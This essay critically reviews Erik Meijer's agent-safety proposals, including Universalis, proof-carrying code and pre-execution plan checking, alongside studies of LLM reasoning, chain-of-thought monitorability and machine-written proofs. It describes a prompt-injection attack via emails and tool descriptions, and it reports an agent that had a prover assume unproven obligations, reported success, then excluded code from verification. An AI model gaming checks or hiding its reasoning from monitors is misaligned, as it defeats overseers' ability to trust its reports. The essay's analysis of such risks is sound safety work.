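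Recent evidence is mostly unfavourable. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave models Prolog programs without an interpreter to run them, and asked whether a certain statement followed from each program. In half the cases it did not, because the researchers had altered a fact that the statement needed. On the hardest problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times but identified the missing fact only 34 times. In 21 cases it named other facts that the program could prove. OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may partly explain these results. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is public, did worse. It identified the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers, and it also rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, apparently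 because it defaulted to "no" and then produced reasons for that answer.

The written reasoning is also likely to become less complete. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence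 for the link between better text prediction and better unwritten reasoning.

The English in Meijer's traces is still useful for monitoring. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitoring a model's written reasoning works better in practical settings than monitoring only its actions. In a trace, the tool calls are actions, and the sentences between them are the closest thing to written reasoning.

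A model that writes Prolog does not necessarily reason in it. The most accurate model that Mellgren and colleagues trained reasoned in English and used Prolog only for the final calculation. Only 1.6% of its programs passed a basic structural check, which required at least one arithmetic constraint and at least one definition besides the main one. Another model, which they rewarded for structure and prompted to review its reasoning before writing code, was 87.7% accurate, about two percentage points below the best model, and 91.5% of its programs passed the check. This is a much better compromise than the models they cite to illustrate a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, which wrote properly structured programs but were only 62% to 74% accurate.

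### Universalis

By his October 2024 talk, Meijer had named the reasoning language Universalis. *Unleashing the Power of End-User Programmable AI* (2025) describes it in more detail and explains that the name honours Leibniz, who planned a universal science. The guiding idea is that code "should be read by domain experts and written by machines", and anyone who can write basic Excel formulas should be able to follow it.

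The first example is about Alice, who buys a kilo of apples for @B dollars and sells them for @S. The user asks for her profit or loss as a percentage, and the model writes two English sentences containing the formulas

$$D = S - B, \qquad P = \frac{D}{B} \times 100.$$

The user can switch between seeing the formulas and their values, as in a spreadsheet. If Alice buys at 10 dollars and sells at 17, the profit is 7 dollars, or 70%. If she sells at 7 instead, the formulas correctly give −3 dollars and −30%, but the sentence around them still says that she "made a profit" of −3 dollars. As with the WEATHER rule, nothing checks the English, which is the part a non-programmer is most likely to rely on.

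Universalis also has conditionals, which a rule made from a single trace lacks. In one example, Erik wants to buy some Microsoft shares if his bitcoin is worth enough. The program looks up both prices, computes both totals and compares them. It presents the two outcomes as a checklist, and the interface crosses out the one that doesn't apply. The engine makes the comparison, so the model doesn't need to see the prices. Universalis has no explicit loops. If a tool converts one file to PDF and the program gives it a list, the engine converts each file in turn. Users can also count, filter and group data in structured English, which Automind translates into Kotlin code.

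Careless errors would stop some of the article's examples from running as printed. In the PDF example, the user supplies @dir, but the program lists the files in @directory, which never gets a value, and the accompanying sentence refers to @src. A pattern for IBM's closing share price looks for a field named "closing", but the field in the data is named "close". The notation also varies between examples. Meijer partly explains this by saying that Automind stores a program as a list of comments and expressions and can display it in different notations, but that doesn't explain the wrong names. An engine would probably catch a variable without a value straight away, so these errors are not much of a reason to doubt the language itself, but they make it hard to tell how much of it Meijer had working.

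Meijer does not discuss the language's limits either. He defends his small examples by arguing that a model handles simple and complex problems with the same mechanism. Even if that is true, models make many more mistakes on complex problems.

### Experiments with models and Prolog

The clearest evidence of this comes from Al-Negheimish and colleagues, who tested eight models on 2,400 problems that required chains of up to 22 rules. The logic was simple, with no recursion and no dead ends. All the models did well on short chains, but most scored close to chance on chains longer than ten rules. GPT-5.5, the best of them, was 67% accurate on chains of 20. SWI-Prolog, a widely used Prolog system, took half a second on the largest programs.

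Longer chains also meant longer programs, up to about 62,000 tokens. The researchers therefore tested four open models on programs of a fixed length, about 2,600 tokens, and accuracy still fell from 85.5% for plain facts to 68% for chains of ten rules. Most of the models were limited to 64,000 tokens per answer, and a higher limit might have helped. Even so, these results support Meijer's approach of having the model write the program and other software run it.

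Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) tested that division in *PrologMCP*. Their software lets a model load a program into Prolog, run it and read any error messages. On 400 logic problems in English, GPT-4.1 was 76.2% accurate when it answered directly and 100% accurate when it wrote Prolog. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 98.8% to 100%. Models that reasoned at length in English did about as well on these problems as models that used Prolog (99.8% and 100%).

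The two methods differed on a harder set of 200 problems, where reasoning in English was 94% to 95% accurate and Prolog 99% to 100%. These problems used an unusual meaning of "not", under which "Charlie is not dull" counts as true in a rule's conditions if the original facts don't include "Charlie is dull", even when the rules imply it. But the researchers told the models in the prompt how to express this "not" in Prolog, which was the difficult part of the translation. Every program also loaded and ran on the first attempt, so the experiment did not test how well errors could be repaired.

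An earlier result also suggests that stronger models gain less from Prolog on ordinary problems. Mellgren and colleagues report figures from Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi, in which Prolog raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 57.1% to 80.4% but GPT-4's only from 92% to 95.2%.

When the engine does the logic, most of the remaining risk is in the translation from English. If the translation is wrong, Prolog will apply the rules correctly and still produce a wrong answer. In *LLM and Prolog, a Marriage in Heaven?*, a thread on the SWI-Prolog users' forum that also mentions Meijer's essay, one participant argues that models translate reliably only when they have seen similar translations before, and that renaming the symbols could break the method. Another participant had tried it with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that it worked after "a bit of badgering".

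Training can improve or worsen the translation. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters whose accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 81.4% to 67.2% during standard reinforcement learning, as its output shrank to short, memorised patterns. A modified method avoided this and raised accuracy on one set of reworded problems from 29.8% to 67.3%.

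## Proofs that a generated program is safe

A generated program can follow a user's request exactly and still do harm, because the user forgot to rule something out or because an attacker wrote part of the model's input. Meijer devotes three paragraphs of "Virtual Machinations" to this problem. His remedy is proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program.

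Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, trace the idea to George Necula's 1998 thesis, and Meijer cites them and Necula. Early uses covered simple properties such as type safety, which rules out mistakes like treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to everything a powerful AI system does. They divide the work into four steps: discover the algorithms, write the specification (a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do), generate the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. AI would do most of this work, but humans would be responsible for the specification, with help from AI.

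The method works because proofs are hard to find but cheap to check. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, a conference talk, compares this to Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can take a long search but anyone can check a completed grid. If *p* is the program, φ the policy and π the proof, a sound checker guarantees that

$$\text{check}(p, \varphi, \pi) = \text{accept} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{every run of } p \text{ obeys } \varphi.$$

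The receiver doesn't have to trust whoever wrote *p* and π. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. An accepted proof shows that *p* satisfies φ, but a rejected program may still be safe. The check also takes φ as given.

### The essay's argument

Programs in Meijer's language are Horn clauses, and he proposes to write policies in the same form, so users have only one language to learn. The policies are preconditions (what must hold before a program runs), postconditions (what must hold afterwards) and invariants (what must hold throughout). In the 2025 article on Universalis, Meijer gives the precondition `[@B>0]` for the price of Alice's apples and compares it to a data-validation rule in Excel.

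Sharing a language doesn't make the proofs easier, though. Most safety policies forbid something that a Horn clause can easily define. For instance, a violation occurs if a program fetches an e-mail and sends it to an address outside the company. Running that rule can find a violation in one run, but a proof has to show that no run could contain one, whatever the e-mails and addresses.

Meijer's next premise, that a simple language makes proofs easier, is better supported. *Return of the Theorem* contrasts his language, Universalis, with Python, where importing a library executes code that could change what addition does. A checker has to rule that out before it can prove anything about 2+3. Universalis has no such feature and no explicit loops, so a checker can often follow every path through a short plan.

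Meijer predicts that models will become 10 to 100 times more capable and will help users write specifications, code and proofs. He doesn't say what the multiple measures, so nobody can test it, though the prediction about proofs is testable.

Meijer concludes from this that "even nontechnical users" could enforce the "logical correctness and ethical compliance" of everything a model computes. That doesn't follow, because a user who can't tell whether a policy forbids the right things gains little from a proof that the program obeys it. Wayne (2026), a long-time teacher of formal methods, writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!" For ethical compliance, someone would also have to write the ethics down as a logical condition.

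### Checking the whole plan before it runs

The essay also doesn't explain how to prove a whole program safe before it runs. Its engine runs each call before the model writes the next, so by the time the program is complete, it has already run.

One solution is to hide values from the model, which then has no reason to wait for them. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer has the model write the whole plan in advance, as structured data. For "Can you fetch and summarize my emails?", the steps are to fetch the e-mails, summarise them and return the summary. Each step that calls a tool specifies the tool, its arguments, a variable for the result and the next step.

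If one of the e-mails contains a prompt injection with instructions to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address, the e-mail can't add a step to the plan, because the plan exists before any tool opens the mailbox. The e-mail can still mislead the summarising tool, which is itself a model. Meijer leaves that risk to conventional filters.

An attacker can also put the same instruction in the description of a tool, which the model reads before it plans. The model may then write a plan that sends the summary to the attacker. Meijer proposes changing "generate then execute" to "generate, verify, then execute", with plans checked against a policy from outside the model. Under his example policy, nothing from `fetch_email` may reach the body of a `send_email` call whose recipient is outside the company. The checker traces the data from `fetch_email` through the summary to the outside address,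 and rejects the plan before the engine fetches any messages.

The printed policy mistakenly refers to the fetched result as `email_summary`. No variable in the malicious plan has that name, so a checker that applied the policy as written would accept the plan.

The model supplies no proof in this example either. An analysis tool such as CodeQL finds the forbidden path by itself. Meijer compares this to Java, which inspects a program's bytecode before running it, and it is closer to that than to proof-carrying code. The model has less to do, but the user has to trust a large analysis tool rather than a small proof checker.

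Checking a plan before running it partly solves the problem of backing up after an irreversible step. The model can revise a rejected plan as often as necessary, because none of it has run. But an approved plan can still fail halfway, for example after sending an e-mail. Meijer accepts that some checks must wait until the program runs. He also notes that nobody has formally measured how writing the plan in advance affects an agent's ability to answer questions.

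### Two text files

Meijer tests his approach on a request to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The deletion tool accepts patterns, and the model takes a shortcut by calling it once with `*.txt`, which deletes every text file. Write *F* for the set of files before the plan runs and *F′* for the set afterwards. The tool promises to remove whatever matches the pattern,

$$\forall f:\; f \text{ matches the pattern} \Rightarrow f \notin F',$$

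and the condition for the whole task is

$$\text{foo.txt} \notin F' \;\wedge\; \text{bar.txt} \notin F'.$$

The shortcut satisfies this condition, so the checker approves it, and the user also loses thesis.txt. Meijer says the model "bears no blame". He connects the mistake to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is that a description of what an action changes doesn't specify what the action leaves unchanged.

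His repair is a frame condition, which says that files that don't match the pattern stay as they were. With it, he writes, the `*.txt` plan fails to verify. As printed, however, it still passes. He adds the condition only to the tool, and thesis.txt does match the tool's pattern. The condition that protects it belongs to the task:

$$\forall f \notin \{\text{foo.txt}, \text{bar.txt}\}:\; f \in F' \Leftrightarrow f \in F.$$

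Now the shortcut fails because it removes thesis.txt. The tool's frame condition is still necessary. Without it, the checker couldn't rule out that deleting foo.txt also removes something else, so it couldn't approve the correct plan either.

Even the corrected specification is incomplete. It covers only which files exist, so a plan would pass if it emptied thesis.txt or e-mailed foo.txt to a stranger before deleting it. If an expert in programming languages can get the specification wrong for a task with two files, nontechnical users will need a lot of help writing one.

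### Safety in the model or around it

A well-trained model might have avoided the shortcut, or asked first. Meijer doesn't want to depend on that, and he regards some of the judgement that models learn in training as a nuisance. In *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility*, he gives a model a tool called the oracle for guidance on difficult personal decisions. The model consults the oracle about a complex medical decision, but when asked about a procedure that raises ethical or legal concerns, it skips the tool and answers directly, citing ethical and legal frameworks. Meijer calls this "alignment-based resistance", where alignment means the training that makes a model act in line with human values.

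Meijer allows that such behaviour may be desirable in some contexts, but says it raises questions about who has sovereignty over an agent built on someone else's model. Those are fair questions for a developer whose product inherits another company's rules. But he prints placeholders instead of the actual questions and answers, so readers can't judge whether the model was right to skip the oracle.

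In the article on Universalis, Meijer goes further and describes training for safety as neither scalable nor compositional. Safety depends on context, he argues, so it should be "layered on top of unconstrained base models and enforced by formal methods". He doesn't explain the two adjectives, but there is a reasonable case for both. A hospital and a school need different rules, and retraining a model for every customer is impractical. A model that refuses harmful requests one at a time may also still combine harmless steps, such as reading a mailbox and sending an e-mail, into a harmful plan. A checker can apply different rules for each customer and examine the whole plan.

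A checker blocks only what someone thought to specify. The model's own judgement is the remaining defence against anything else, and Meijer's proposal removes it. For example, if an employee asks for a cruel message to a colleague, the plan passes the e-mail policy because the recipient works for the company. A trained model might refuse to write the message, but an unconstrained one would write it.

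Meijer says in a 2026 talk that people routinely get around safety training. That is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but it doesn't justify removing it, because the checker's guarantee is the same whichever model wrote the plan. Meijer writes in *Guardians of the Agents* that "real security is typically a series of hoops", and training could be one of them. An unconstrained model would refuse fewer legitimate requests. Whether that is worth the lost protection depends on how often models refuse wrongly and how often they prevent harm that no rule covers, and Meijer gives no figures for either.

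Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, present a similar guarantee as a fail-safe, like the control rods that drop into a nuclear reactor when active control is lost. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, rather than individual plans. Their proof allows the model to take any action and shows that the framework still enforces its policy. It assumes that every outside effect passes through the interface they checked, and it excludes truthfulness and other properties of what the model says.

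### Business rules and the one-dollar car

In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer argues that an agent should count as unsafe until someone proves that its plan is safe. This reverses the presumption of innocence. Courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. With agents, he argues, running a harmful plan is far worse than rejecting a harmless one, since the model can easily generate another plan.

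His example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell him a car for $1. In Meijer's version, the model can't simply agree. It has to write the deal as a small program in Horn clauses, and a verifier compares this with the dealer's rules, one of which sets a minimum price for each car. Both define sets of possible deals, each consisting of a customer, a model of car and a price. If *P* is the set of deals the program would make and *R* the set the rules allow, the program is safe when

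$$P \subseteq R.$$

Meijer tests this with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The solver looks for a counterexample, a deal that is in *P* but not in *R*. If the minimum price for the car is $50,000, a sale at $1 is a counterexample and the verifier rejects the program. If the solver shows that there is no counterexample, the sale can go ahead.

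This is the most convincing of Meijer's examples, because the rule is short, a sales manager could read it, and breaking it costs money. He acknowledges that a company has to formalise its business rules before anyone can check a program against them. Whoever writes the rules still has to anticipate what might go wrong. A rule about sale prices alone would allow a program to sell the car at the minimum price and promise a $49,999 refund.

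In another talk, transcribed in AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), Meijer concedes that it is "impossible to write a formal proof that an answer is safe", because the safety of a text is not a mathematical property. He considers this tolerable because words do nothing until a person acts on them, whereas an agent with tools can empty a bank account and then return a safe answer. He therefore wants to prove that the agent's plan of action is safe. He says he is "just stealing" the solution from the academics who invented proof-carrying code in the 1990s.

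The concession is right, but it leaves much less than the "ethical compliance of all computations" that Meijer promised. Words and actions are also harder to separate than he suggests, because many actions consist of words. A checker can prove that an e-mail goes only to a colleague, but not that it is honest. If another agent reads the e-mail, it may act on it without any person being involved.

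Meijer also says in this talk that people should stop designing languages for humans, since machines will write, check and run the programs. But in *Return of the Theorem*, he praises Universalis because people can read it. To supervise their agents, nontechnical users need to understand at least the policy, even if they never see the program.

### Machine-written proofs in 2026

The forecast that models would write useful proofs has come true. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

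The proofs cover 239 entry points that developers already used for fuzz testing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

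Claude succeeded with machine code, which nobody designed to be easy to reason about, so models evidently don't need a simple language to write such proofs. But the proofs are long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines in total, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, which is more than 30 lines per instruction. A simpler language might shorten them a good deal.

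The specifications were unusually easy to get because software derived them from the existing fuzz tests. The same property, that the library does not crash, suits all 123 libraries. Meijer's policies, by contrast, concern who may receive an e-mail or what a car may cost, and no existing test suite contains them.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote more of the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly all of a collection of security software in SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada suited to formal proof. The checking software, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 proof obligations, the statements it had to establish. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand. The estimate rests on one comparison, in which a junior developer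 needed about six weeks for an encryption module that took about six hours to supervise.

Most of the collection is proved only to run without errors such as overflow, not to compute the right results, and several defects passed the prover. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two of the values that are hashed to make each session key. The standard requires the hash of $K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \mathit{id}$, where $\|$ joins values end to end, but the agent used $K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \mathit{id}$. Every proof still succeeded, because no one had specified the order of the values. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the opening handshake succeeded but the first encrypted packet failed. In another module, an encoding routine was correct only for the smallest of the standard's parameter sets, and test data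 for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

An agent also cheated by inserting commands that told the prover to assume obligations the agent couldn't prove, and then reported success. Philipp caught this by reading the code and banned the trick, but the agent then excluded many pieces of code from verification. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer says that an independent checker makes his scheme "watertight" because it rejects any false proof. Philipp's agent didn't need a false proof because it could change what the prover had to check. Meijer's outside policy would prevent this as long as the model can't edit it.

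But in his design, a model still translates the user's question into the specification that the plan must meet, although the business rules come from outside. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect evidence that such translations often go wrong. When one agent translated graduate-level mathematics into the proof language Lean, 89.5% of its statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

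Some unfaithful translations make a false claim provable. When given the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45), one system declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so a checker would accept a proof of the wrong answer. Using another model as a reviewer helps only partly. In a study of program specifications, model reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

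Philipp mainly relies on a person to compare each specification with the published standard, and he suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable versions. That could work for SSH, but for a request to tidy up a folder of text files, the only standard is what the user had in mind.
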